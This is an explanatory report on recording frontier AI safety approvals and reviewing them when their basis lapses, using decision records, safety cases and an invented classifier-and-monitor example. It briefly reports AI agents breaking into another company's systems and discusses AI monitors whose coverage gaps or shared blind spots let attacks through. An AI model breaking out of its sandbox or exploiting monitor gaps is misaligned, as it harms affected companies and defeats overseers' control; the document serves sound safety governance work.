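# Documenting AI safety decisions and reviewing them when their basis lapses

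## What it means for the basis of a safety approval to lapse

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before such a company trains a new model, gives its staff access or releases it to the public, someone has to judge that the risk is acceptable. That judgment is a safety approval. It rests on facts about how the model performed in tests, what protections surround it, and who can use it and for what. Some of those facts can stop being true while the approval stays in force. For example, engineers may connect the model to new tools, a filter that once worked may start to miss attacks, or the person who understood the test results may take another job. Documenting a safety decision means recording the facts behind it so that someone can check them later, and reviewing it means reconsidering the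 decision once those facts have changed.

### What developers decide, and who signs

Public release is the most visible decision about a model, but it comes late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and it relies on different protections at each one. During training, when the company is less certain how the model tends to behave, it relies on the sandbox and on monitoring. Once the model has broader access, alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) and controls in the surrounding system matter more. The reasons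 for approving training are therefore not enough to justify approving release.

A decision to train a model can be as serious as a decision to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) requires the company to hold back a model at the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further, arguing that any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) should have structured safety documentation before it continues. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).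 Eight of the companies set conditions for halting deployment, and seven set conditions for halting development.

Safety frameworks cover internal use less consistently than external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessment to covered models that it deploys externally but only to some internal deployments, where the concern is that a model could get around human oversight. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in an earlier report, or if the model is doing large-scale, fully autonomous research.

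The remaining type of decision, which has no launch date, is to add, weaken or remove a safeguard, meaning any technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models with certain dangerous capabilities, so that the standard no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the weapons scenario behind the standard involved large numbers of people with access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards wholesale) was more likely than theft to give that many people access, and that the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much.

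Specialists at Anthropic draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Both bodies must give explicit approval when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway.

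At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to 卜's Chinese press account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the September guidelines set a stricter procedure for training runs, in which someone from another team writes a dissenting report and then the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist each hold a veto. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so these arrangements may change soon. At both companies, though, the people who sign depend largely on other people's account of the facts, and they have no particular reason to notice if it goes out of date.

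### The terms

In a hypothetical case, a developer lets its engineers write code with a new model that has access to internal systems. In tests in March, the model could not carry out a long network intrusion by itself. A second AI system, the monitor, reads every action the model takes. An on-call team can stop a session within half an hour of an alert.

- *Basis for approval*: the facts, evidence and assumptions that made a decision to proceed acceptable when the developer took it. Here it consists of the March tests, the monitor's coverage and the on-call team.
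- *Validity condition*: a checkable statement that must stay true for the approval to stand. One such statement is "the monitor reads every action that the model takes."
- *Lapse*: the state in which a validity condition no longer holds, or the developer can no longer show that it holds, whether or not harm has followed. If the engineers move some of the model's jobs to machines that the monitor does not cover, the approval has lapsed.
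- *Review trigger*: an event, a measurement or a date that obliges the developer to re-examine an approval. The developer could decide that any move to new machines counts as one.
- *Residual risk*: the risk that remains after safeguards and that someone with authority has accepted. In this case it includes whatever damage the model could do in the half hour before the on-call team steps in.
- *Safety case*: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer might write one to argue, from the tests, the monitor and the team, that its engineers can safely use this model on internal systems.

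In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". If the system's use or setting changes, the argument may no longer apply, even if every sentence in it was correct at the time of approval.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what a validity condition could look like for a real model. A hypothetical developer leaves one margin for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools), and another for additional training with a tenth of the computing power used in the original run. Once developments exceed these margins, the developer must prepare a new safety case. The condition does not depend on an accident happening, so someone can tell that it has lapsed by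 checking a calendar or a training log.

Anthropic describes residual risk as "leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", a quantity that no one can measure well. Accepting that risk is a separate decision, and it has a basis too, because Anthropic undertakes to explain in each Risk Report why it believes the benefits justify the risk. Where the decision depends on marginal risk, part of its basis lies outside the company. If a competitor greatly improved its safeguards, Anthropic's argument could weaken even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

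### Breach, failure and lapse

The basis for a safety approval lapses when the reasons for the approval are no longer true, even if the approval is still on file. A lapse is hardest to see when there is no breach or failure. A breach occurs when somebody breaks a rule, as when an engineer in the invented case switches off the monitor without the written permission that the developer requires. A failure occurs when a safeguard does not work and harm follows, as when the monitor is running but misses an intrusion and the model wipes a customer's data. The basis can lapse while the monitor is on, the staff keep to the rules and no data goes missing. For example, a quarter of the model's jobs may now run on machines that the monitor does not read, or the engineers may have given the model better tools, with which it would pass the intrusion test that it failed in March.

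Companies have many processes for catching breaches and failures. Anthropic lets staff report possible noncompliance anonymously, investigates the reports and updates its board every quarter. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes. At OpenAI, teams should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These measures are useful, but none would reliably detect the unmonitored jobs, because nobody has done anything to report and the monitor cannot raise an alert about activity it does not read.

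The categories overlap at the edges, because a failure can expose an earlier lapse. For example, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into another company's systems, showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Any approval that relied on the sandbox alone already lacked a sound basis before the break-in, and perhaps never had one. Strictly speaking, an approval that rested on a false belief from the start was a mistake and did not lapse. This makes little difference to what the developer should do next, because once the error comes to light, the developer can no longer show that the condition holds, and the definition above covers that case.

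When the basis of an approval lapses, the developer loses its stated justification for thinking the model safe enough. This does not mean that the model is dangerous. If other protections turn out to be sufficient, the developer can keep the approval in place for new reasons.

Models, software and staff change every week, and if every change reopened every approval, developers would have no time for other work. Anthropic had a version of this problem with its early policy, which called for repeating its comprehensive assessments after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. The company found that this pushed teams to evaluate frequently at the expense of thoroughness, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. Validity conditions are meant to avoid the problem by separating the changes that matter from those that do not. For example, moving the model's jobs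 to new machines matters if the approval depended on a monitor tied to the old ones. But developers may not be able to pick the right conditions in advance. In the same 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed beforehand, partly because such tests might miss emerging risks.

### Why a record is necessary, and why it is not enough

If an approval doesn't record the conditions it depends on, others can't easily check whether those conditions still hold. Suppose the approval in the invented case is an email containing only the words "approved for internal use". The engineer who later moves the jobs has read the email and complied with it. She would learn that the approval depended on the monitor's coverage only if she happened to ask someone who took part in the decision.

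Anthropic's decision on insiders shows the benefit of giving reasons. Because the company published its reasons, an outsider can extract a condition, roughly "only a few employees could steal the model", and ask whether it still holds. The company's growth gives some reason to ask. In July 2026, Anthropic mentioned its "ongoing growth" when it stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all regular-clearance staff and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Access controls could keep the number of potential thieves low even as staff numbers grow, and the published policy does not settle whether that number has risen. If the changelog had recorded only that sophisticated insiders were now out of scope, hardly anyone would have known that the number of employees was relevant.

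However, a record helps only if someone compares it with the present. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example of how this might work. A jailbreak for a released model appears on social media. The incident response team checks whether the safety case from the time of release allowed for such an attack, and uses the answer to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient or need improvement. Without the safety case, the team would have to start by guessing what the safeguards were supposed to withstand.

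In that example, an outsider's post prompts the comparison. When a basis lapses quietly, nothing does, so the developer has to arrange a prompt. Anthropic has done this for a limited class of decisions. When it deploys certain models internally between two Risk Reports, it later discusses whether the decision still appears reasonable given noteworthy new information. It also commits to reporting noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from the description in its previous report. OpenAI's September guidelines tie the prompt more closely to the safety argument. As 卜 reports, discovering a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, should immediately set in motion a plan to pause all related training runs. OpenAI still regards full safety cases as an aspiration, so it is too early to tell how this works in practice.

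In March 2025, METR compared the policies of twelve companies and listed nine elements that recur across them. A duty to reopen an earlier approval when the reasons for it change is not on the list. Repeat evaluations after deployment come closest. All twelve companies planned to update their policies, but a new policy does not by itself require anyone to review the approvals granted under the old one.

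### Where lapses come from

Most lapses have one of three sources. First, the model or the evidence about it may change, because further training or better tools make the model more capable than it was in the tests, or because researchers find that the tests measured the wrong thing. This can happen without any incident. OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring to all tool use by its Astra model after concluding in August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities (Help Net Security also reported this). Second, a safeguard may weaken, because attackers learn to get round it or because engineers alter a system on which it depends. Third, people may leave. If the two members of the on-call team who could recognise an intrusion leave the company, the developer can no longer rely on the half-hour response, even though the model and the monitor have not changed. Departing staff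 also take with them their knowledge of why the developer approved something, which makes the other kinds of lapse harder to find.

Recording, reconstruction and review address different parts of this problem. Recording happens when the decision is made, while the reasons are fresh and the people who hold them are available. Its most useful product is a list of validity conditions. If nobody made a record, someone has to reconstruct one from old messages, test logs and interviews. The result deserves less confidence, because people remember their reasons as better than they were. In a review, the reviewer compares the conditions from either source with the present. The developer can then confirm the approval, change its terms or withdraw it, and the new decision needs its own record. Without conditions to compare, a reviewer can still ask whether the model seems safe today. That may be well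 worth asking, but it means making the decision again from scratch, and it doesn't show which of the old reasons has failed or which other approvals depended on that reason.

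## What a useful safety decision record contains

A decision record is a dated document stating what a developer decided, who decided it, on what evidence, and which options it rejected and why. It should also list the conditions under which the approval remains valid. AI developers can build on earlier practice. Defence engineers keep running lists of the hazards in their equipment, and planners and programmers have been trying since about 1970 to record the reasons for design choices. Many of the early attempts failed, mostly because the records took too much work to write.

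### Where the format comes from

Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, proposed the issue-based information system, a way of taking notes that needs no computer. A group writes down each question it faces (an issue), the possible answers (positions) and the arguments for and against each answer. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) reports that the United Nations, the European Commission and the West German parliament, among others, ran projects with the method between 1970 and 1980, and that none of the projects got past the pilot stage.

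Co-author Raymond McCall blamed two gaps in the notation. Users could not show that the answer to one question depended on the answer to another, and they left out questions that nobody debated. People designing a kitchen, for example, don't argue about the size of the family, but it affects the layout. McCall's version of the method included both kinds of information. The undebated facts matter a great deal for safety approvals. Nobody at an approval meeting argues about which version of the model the testers used, but that fact is often among the first to go out of date.

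A later notation called questions, options and criteria has designers compare the possible answers against stated criteria. Michael Nygard's architecture decision record, introduced in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), is much simpler. It is a text file of one or two pages with a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. Nygard worried that newcomers to a software project who were puzzled by a past decision could only accept it blindly or change it blindly if they didn't know the reasons for it. His format has no separate field for the options, but some later users have added one. For example, *Use Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, from the open-source software project JabRef, lists the "considered options".

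The remaining precedent is the hazard log. Engineers following the guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazard Log* record what a system is for, how they evaluated each hazard and how much risk remains. Someone then either recommends further action or formally accepts the hazard. The ministry's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes the log as the principal means of tracking hazards and the decisions made about them. A safety approval needs a formal acceptance of risk, which software teams can usually do without.

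### An invented record

The company, the model and all the figures in this example are invented. The company wants to sell access to a model, version A, that can answer detailed questions about pathogens. The company has two safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons. A classifier (a smaller AI system that sorts text into categories) blocks requests that look dangerous. An account monitor searches for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and alerts a human reviewer, who can suspend the account.

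| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and status | Record 31: release of version A. Accepted 4 May 2026. |
| Decision | We will give paying customers access to version A, with the classifier and the account monitor running on all accounts. |
| Context | Version A gives better answers about pathogens than our earlier models. We have told customers to expect it by mid-May. |
| Options considered | Release with both safeguards; the same, plus automatic suspension of every account that the monitor flags; a month's delay to improve the classifier. |
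| Reasons for rejection | Automatic suspension: in a two-week trial, 57 of 60 alerts concerned legitimate researchers. Test attackers needed at least a day to learn anything useful, so waiting an hour for a reviewer adds little risk. Delay: the classifier team expected only a small improvement. |
| Evidence | The classifier stopped 380 of 400 test attacks (95%), 13–17 April. The monitor caught 160 of 200 other attacks (80%) with the classifier switched off, 20–24 April. All tests used version A. |
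| Dissent | J. Marsh (testing) expects people who can disguise a request from the classifier to be good at hiding from the monitor too. |
| Residual risk | If the two layers fail independently, 1% of attacks pass. If they do not, up to 5% could. Accepted by R. Lind, head of research. |
| Responsible person | T. Adeyemi, safeguards lead. |
| Validity conditions | Customers use version A. The classifier stops at least 95% of test attacks. The monitor covers every account and catches at least 80%. M. Hale and P. Novak answer every alert within an hour. A successful attack still takes at least a day. |
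| Review date | 4 November 2026, or earlier if a condition fails. |

The 1% is the product of the two failure rates. The classifier misses 5% of attacks, and the company expects the monitor to miss 20% of those. This assumes the attacks that get past the classifier are no harder for the monitor to catch than other attacks. The company hasn't checked this, because it tested the two safeguards on different attacks. If the same disguises defeat both, every attack the classifier misses could also get past the monitor, which is where the 5% comes from.

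The figure also depends on Hale and Novak answering the monitor's alerts, because the monitor can only raise them. If nobody answers, the rate is again 5%, even if both pieces of software work perfectly.

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

People will apply a vague decision to cases it wasn't meant to cover. A colleague who reads only "version A approved" might give the model to a business partner without the monitor, believing the approval covered this. Nygard advises writing the decision as a full sentence beginning "We will", which makes it harder to leave out who gets what.

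The context should include awkward facts. Nygard wanted it to cover political and social pressures as well as technical ones, all in neutral language. If the company had left out its promise to customers, a reviewer in November would have no way to know that the deadline might have influenced the decision not to delay.

If a record omits the options considered and the reasons for rejecting them, a later team may repeat an old argument or, worse, assume that somebody must have thought of the obvious alternative. The University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material* explains that, in design generally, when someone later finds an apparently better solution, the rationale shows whether the designers rejected it for a reason or never considered it.

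A record should include the versions, dates and counts behind its evidence. If it gave only the 95%, people would keep quoting that figure after customers had moved to version B. The count matters because 19 successes out of 20 is also 95%, and a classifier that stops only 75% of attacks could get that result by luck. With 380 out of 400, the true rate for attacks of that kind probably lies between 92% and 97%. It also helps to separate measurements from predictions, because designers often mispredict performance. Fischer and colleagues note that people can compare a prediction with actual use if somebody wrote it down. In the invented record, the 95% and the 80% are measurements, but the 1% is a prediction.

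If the record omits dissent, later readers will think that everyone agreed. Marsh's objection is valuable because it suggests an easy test: running the 20 attacks that got past the classifier against the monitor. Twenty is a small sample, but if the monitor missed 15 of them, the 1% figure would no longer be credible. People may not volunteer objections when a launch is close, which is a good reason to assign someone to write them, as OpenAI's September guidelines reportedly do.

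When nobody states the residual risk, people gradually come to read "approved" as "safe". The statement should specify whether the risk is per attempt or per attacker, so that Lind knows which she is accepting. An attacker who makes a hundred separate attempts, each from a new account and each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The field should also name the person who accepted the risk, because otherwise the company can't show that anyone with the authority to accept it did so.

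The record names one person responsible for noticing when one of the decision's conditions fails. If it listed "the safety team" instead, each member could assume that another was checking. The record also gives the person's job title, because people change roles.

Nygard didn't include validity conditions. He expected changes in a project's context to show when an old decision needed changing. That is plausible for a small team whose programmers read the records as they work on the code, but much less plausible for a large company, where the person who moves Hale to another project may never have heard of Record 31. A condition such as "The safeguards remain adequate" would be useless, because checking it would mean repeating the whole approval.

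The review date is there for changes that the conditions don't cover. For example, attackers might adopt a method that isn't in the test set, and the classifier would then keep scoring 95% while its real performance fell. The record also includes a status so that a reader who finds two contradictory records can tell which one is in force. Cognitect keeps reversed decisions on file, marks them as superseded with a reference to the replacement, and never reuses a record's number.

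### Rejected safeguards and decisions to do nothing

A useful record includes the safeguards the company rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. A rejected safeguard has no code, maintainer or alerts to show that anyone considered it, so if nobody records the rejection, the idea and the reasons against it can be lost. Those reasons can also go out of date as easily as the reasons for an approval. The invented company rejected automatic suspension partly because an attacker needed at least a day to learn anything useful from version A. Suppose that version B gives the same help in twenty minutes. Hale and Novak still answer within an hour, and the classifier and monitor score as well as before, but an hour is now too long. A reviewer who checked only the adopted safeguards would find all of them working. With the rejected option on record, the reviewer could also see that the company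 had considered a remedy and that one of the two reasons against it no longer held.

The other reason might still hold, and it is worth keeping for the opposite purpose, so that an engineer who thinks of automatic suspension next year learns that 57 of the 60 accounts it would have cut off belonged to legitimate researchers.

Decisions to do nothing are even easier to lose. Suppose a tester finds that the monitor catches fewer attacks in Hungarian, and the company decides to leave it alone because it has few Hungarian-speaking customers. Without a record, outsiders, and soon the company's own staff, can't tell whether the company made a decision or never noticed the problem. The ministry's rule for hazard logs is a good model. Engineers who consider a hazard irrelevant should close the entry rather than delete it, and mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with a justification.

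The Hungarian decision could have its own short record. It would begin "We will leave the monitor unchanged for Hungarian", give the tester's results, name the person who accepted the extra risk, and set a condition such as "fewer than 1% of accounts write in Hungarian". A review date is particularly important here because no launch or maintenance job will remind anyone of the question. If the company has only put off the decision, it should leave the status as "proposed" and name someone to settle it by a certain day. Some templates, such as Clan's *Decision record template by Michael Nygard*, also allow the status "rejected", so a proposal the company turned down can have its own record.

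### Whether written reasons help

The most direct evidence comes from software design. Falessi, Cantone and Becker (2006), in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making*, gave 50 master's students in Rome the design of an invented hospital system whose requirements had changed and whose original designers had left. Each student reconsidered two design decisions. For one, the student received the earlier decision, its objectives, the alternatives and a score for how well each alternative met each objective, while for the other the student received only the outcome. The students then settled their decisions in teams of five.

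Students working alone chose correctly 86% of the time with the written reasons and 64% without them. The figures for teams were 67% and 11%. Both differences were statistically significant, and the reasons did not significantly affect how long a decision took. The team result is less dramatic than it looks, partly because only nine teams remained in the analysis and the percentages represent six teams against one. A team also seems to have scored only when all five of its linked decisions were right. At the students' individual rates, five independent choices would all be right about 47% of the time with the reasons and 11% without them, so the scoring could account for much of the gap.

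"Correct" here means only that an answer was the most common one, though the experimenters thought it was also the most useful in every case. Similarly, *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* reports a small experiment with ten experienced architects, in which those who gave better reasons also produced better designs. However, good architects may be better at both.

To find out which fields people need, Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, had another 50 students use records with 13 fields for five different tasks, then rate each field as required, optional or useless. On average, 91% called the issue required, 72% the alternatives and 67% the arguments. Only 49% called assumptions required and 25% status, but both ratings varied with the task. Students found assumptions more useful when checking a design or estimating the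 effects of a change than when looking for errors in the original designer's knowledge. Reviewing an approval after something has changed is more like the first two tasks, so a safety record should keep assumptions despite their middling average.

Practitioners mostly think written reasons are important but tend to leave out the unflattering ones. *A Survey of Architecture Design Rationale* (Tang, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2008) analysed answers from 81 software designers and architects with an average of 17 years in the industry. Of these, 85% rated such reasons as important for justifying a design. While 79% often or always recorded their assumptions and 69% the benefits of a design, only 36% recorded its weaknesses. Thirty-five of the 81 often or always recorded the options they had discarded, and 29 seldom or never did. The gap between what they considered and what they recorded was widest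 for whether they were certain a design would work, which 85% frequently considered but only 47% frequently wrote down.

The respondents described their own habits, and the researchers found most of them through personal contacts, so designers who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer. If so, ordinary practice is probably worse. People who write safety approvals may have the same habit of leaving out weaknesses. That is a reason to give dissent and residual risk their own fields, since an empty field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph.

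None of this research involved safety approvals. It supports only the claim that people who must revisit someone else's decision do better when they are given the reasons for it. It doesn't show whether they will look for the reasons if nobody provides them.

### The cost of writing records

The case against decision records is that they take time and then nobody reads them. In Tang and colleagues' survey, 60% of respondents gave lack of time or budget as a reason for not recording their reasoning, while only 10% thought recording it was useless. Fischer and colleagues found that architecture students recorded their reasoning willingly until they began to draw actual buildings, then stopped almost completely. Even with software to help, many users found that the effort exceeded the immediate benefit, and the people who write down the reasons are rarely the ones who later need them.

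A useful record is short. Cognitect found that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, and *Architecture Decision Record*, a short guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends a single page with links to supporting material. Short records can also be quick to write. In a training session for their hospital experiment, Falessi and colleagues found that writing a record from scratch took 17 minutes on average and updating one took three. A safety record would take longer, since someone has to collect the test results and ask for objections, but the approval requires much of that work anyway. Missing records also waste time. In an experience report for the Agile Alliance, Joe Runde recalled spending his first two months at IBM chasing people by phone, email and chat to find out what his team could and couldn't build.

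A developer can also write fewer records. Cognitect's teams record only decisions that significantly affect a system, and a safety team could limit itself to those that would be expensive or hard to reverse. Reversibility depends on whether the developer can undo a decision's consequences. An engineer can switch the invented company's classifier off and on again in a minute, but nobody can take back what an attacker learned while it was off, so the company should record even a brief shutdown.

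The best time to write the record is when the decision is made, before anyone knows the outcome. But the days before a launch are also when staff have the least time, and Falessi and colleagues warn that a team short of time leaves documentation until last and never gets to it.

One way around this is to have the approver sign the record itself. The most productive user that Fischer and colleagues describe was a physician who wrote the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health policy in 11 weeks. He had a motive that the architecture students lacked, because he had been hired to produce that collection of issues and arguments. If Lind won't approve version A until she has a completed Record 31, the team that wants the launch has a similar motive to write it. But the team may then write whatever gets the signature, which makes it more important that somebody outside the team fills in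 the dissent.

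## Linking each approval to the conditions it depends on

Record 31, the invented approval of version A, ends with a list of validity conditions. If one of them fails, a reader can tell that the approval has a problem, but not how much of the approval is affected. For example, the record doesn't show that the 1% residual risk depends on Hale and Novak answering alerts within an hour. Safety engineers record such dependencies in a safety case and use them to work out what a change affects.

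### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is whatever establishes the relevant facts, such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Koopman (2021), an autonomous vehicle engineer, gives an example. The claim is that a vehicle avoids pedestrians, the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres around them, and the evidence comes from tests, analysis and simulations. Engineers usually divide a large claim into smaller ones, in this case that the vehicle detects pedestrians, that it steers around them, and that it stops if it can't steer around them.

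The argument's context and assumptions also matter when things change. The context specifies the circumstances a claim covers, such as an aircraft's operating limits. An assumption is something the argument uses without proving it.

Engineers mostly write safety cases in one of two forms. Claims-arguments-evidence uses the three terms above. Goal Structuring Notation is a type of diagram in which claims are "goals" and evidence is "solutions". Solid arrows run from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows connect the goal to its context and assumptions. According to Feakins and colleagues, three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation in 2014.

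In outline, Record 31 would look like this:

- Claim 1: the risk of selling access to version A is acceptable. Context: customers use version A, with both safeguards on every account.
  - Claim 2: about 1% of attacks get past both safeguards. Assumption: attacks that beat the classifier are no harder for the monitor than other attacks.
    - Claim 3: the classifier stops at least 95% of attacks. Evidence: it stopped 380 of 400.
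    - Claim 4: the monitor flags at least 80% of attacks. Evidence: it caught 160 of 200.
    - Claim 5: a reviewer suspends a flagged account before the attacker learns anything useful. Evidence: Hale and Novak answer within an hour, and test attackers needed at least a day.

Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI template for giving no argument that connects its evidence to its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. If the invented company went straight from "380 of 400" to "the risk is acceptable", readers couldn't see that the approval also depends on the monitor, the reviewers and an untested assumption.

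### How to trace a change

Regulations, evidence and designs all change after a system enters service. *A systematic approach to safety case maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) gives a method for assessing how such changes affect the safety argument. From the literature and conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, Kelly and McDermid found that changes that looked harmless could matter a great deal. Knock-on effects were hard to trace through arguments written in ordinary prose, and the unstated assumptions in many safety cases made this harder.

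Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the method on the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The main claim is that the system responds in under five seconds. The slowest possible response was 2.7 seconds according to an analysis of the program code, and the slowest in tests was 2.4 seconds. Then someone discovers a flaw in the tool used for the code analysis.

1. *Identify the challenged element.* The engineer turns the news into a challenge to a particular item in the diagram. Here it is the results of the code analysis.
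2. *Trace what depends on it.* The engineer follows the arrows up from those results to the 2.7-second claim, and from there to the five-second claim. A challenge to context or an assumption spreads further, because every claim below it inherits the problem. The rules are deliberately pessimistic and mark everything that the change could affect.
3. *Decide what still stands.* The engineer examines each marked item. The five-second claim survives because it still has the test result behind it, with 2.6 seconds to spare, but its support is weaker than before.
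4. *Repair the argument.* The engineer could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair, find a different kind of evidence or rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. Kelly and McDermid prefer the rerun, since only the tool was at fault. If it gives 2.9 seconds, the engineer changes the 2.7-second claim and leaves the five-second one alone. A repair can damage other parts of the argument, so the engineer has to trace its effects too.
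5. *Record the change.* The record should include the marked items that turned out to be unaffected, with reasons, much as a hazard log keeps the hazards that engineers have dismissed.

The flawed tool does little to weaken the reactor case because the case has a safety margin and two different sources of evidence. Kelly and McDermid recommend building both into a safety argument from the start. They compare a margin to a car's crumple zone because it absorbs a change before the change reaches higher-level claims.

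### Changing one assumption in Record 31

Suppose Marsh tests the monitor on the 20 attacks that beat the classifier, and the monitor misses 15. This result challenges the assumption under claim 2. Under the pessimistic rules, the damage could extend up to claim 1 and down to claims 3, 4 and 5, so somebody has to check all of them.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3: classifier | Stands | The classifier test didn't involve the monitor. |
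| 4: monitor | True, but no longer enough to support claim 2 | The monitor catches 80% of attacks in general, but it caught only 25% of those that beat the classifier. |
| 5: reviewers | Stands | Hale and Novak still answer in time when the monitor raises an alert. |
| 2: both safeguards | Fails | The classifier misses 5% of attacks and the monitor misses 75% of those, so 3.75% get through. |
| 1: acceptable risk | Undecided | Lind accepted the risk when the best estimate was 1%. |

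Claim 4 is the easiest to get wrong, because a reviewer who checked only whether the monitor still met its 80% target would conclude that nothing had changed.

The sample is only 20 attacks, so the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. At those rates, between 2.5% and 4.6% of all attacks would get through. Even 2.5% is more than twice the original estimate.

Lind should decide again, even though the record warned that up to 5% of attacks might pass. She accepted 5% as a possibility, but the best estimate is now close to that. An attacker who makes a hundred separate attempts would have a 98% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% before.

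Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether a weaker requirement, a narrower context or additional evidence would rescue the argument. Lind could accept a risk of about 4%. The company could sell access only to laboratories whose identity it has verified. Or engineers could retrain the monitor to recognise the disguises, and Marsh would then test it on new attacks in case it had only learned the original 20. The retrained monitor might also raise more alerts than the 60 it raised in the earlier two-week trial, nearly all of which were about legitimate researchers. If it now raised 180, Hale and Novak might not answer every alert within an hour, so claim 5 might no longer hold.

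This can be done by hand for five claims, but Kelly and McDermid found software essential for anything beyond trivial examples. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of such methods, reports that companies still do the work manually, which is expensive and leads to errors. It also found that existing methods mark more elements than a change affects. That is safer than missing some, but engineers who repeatedly clear unaffected items may start clearing marked items without checking them.

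Tracing is easier when each claim is linked to the hazard analysis behind it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) does this with a method that lists the harms to avoid, the controls that should prevent them and the ways those controls could fail. When an engineer updates the analysis after an incident or a change to the system, they can follow the links to find which claims need revision.

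### Turning an assumption into an indicator

Tracing can't begin until someone notices that an element is in doubt. Marsh's test was a one-off, so the company needs a regular way to notice such doubts. Developers of autonomous vehicles use safety indicators, which are measurements that show whether a condition still holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for these vehicles, calls for such measurements, which it calls "safety performance indicators".

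The standard's definition covers any performance metric specifically related to safety. Koopman, who worked with the standards organisation UL to develop the standard, thought this was so general that people would include things like how smoothly a car takes corners. His blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) proposes that an indicator must have a threshold and relate to a particular claim in the safety case, which is false if the measurement crosses that threshold.

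A claim in a safety case can be breached without anyone being hurt. Suppose the safety case claims that a car's camera misses no more than 1% of pedestrians, and road data show that it misses 2%. The claim is false even if another sensor detected every pedestrian the camera missed, and engineers need to re-examine whatever depends on it. On the other hand, an accident doesn't necessarily count as a breach. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit, so engineers have to check the record of the whole fleet.

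UL 4600 doesn't set pass marks or acceptable levels of risk, so each company has to choose its own thresholds. Even a threshold that looks obvious can be a poor choice. Record 31 requires the classifier to stop at least 95% of test attacks, and in April it stopped exactly 95%. If its true rate is 95% and Marsh repeats the test with 400 new attacks of the same kind, it will fall short by chance about 44% of the time, often enough that people would soon learn to ignore the result.

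The company could instead call a review when the classifier stops fewer than 372 of 400 attacks, or 93%. Chance alone would then cause a review about 3% of the time, while a classifier that had fallen to 90% would trigger one about 98% of the time. A smaller decline could go unnoticed, so the approval must still hold if one occurs. If Lind approved the release on the basis that 90% was enough, she would be accepting a residual risk of 2% instead of 1%, even if the safeguards failed independently. To have a margin, the company must either accept more risk or build a better classifier.

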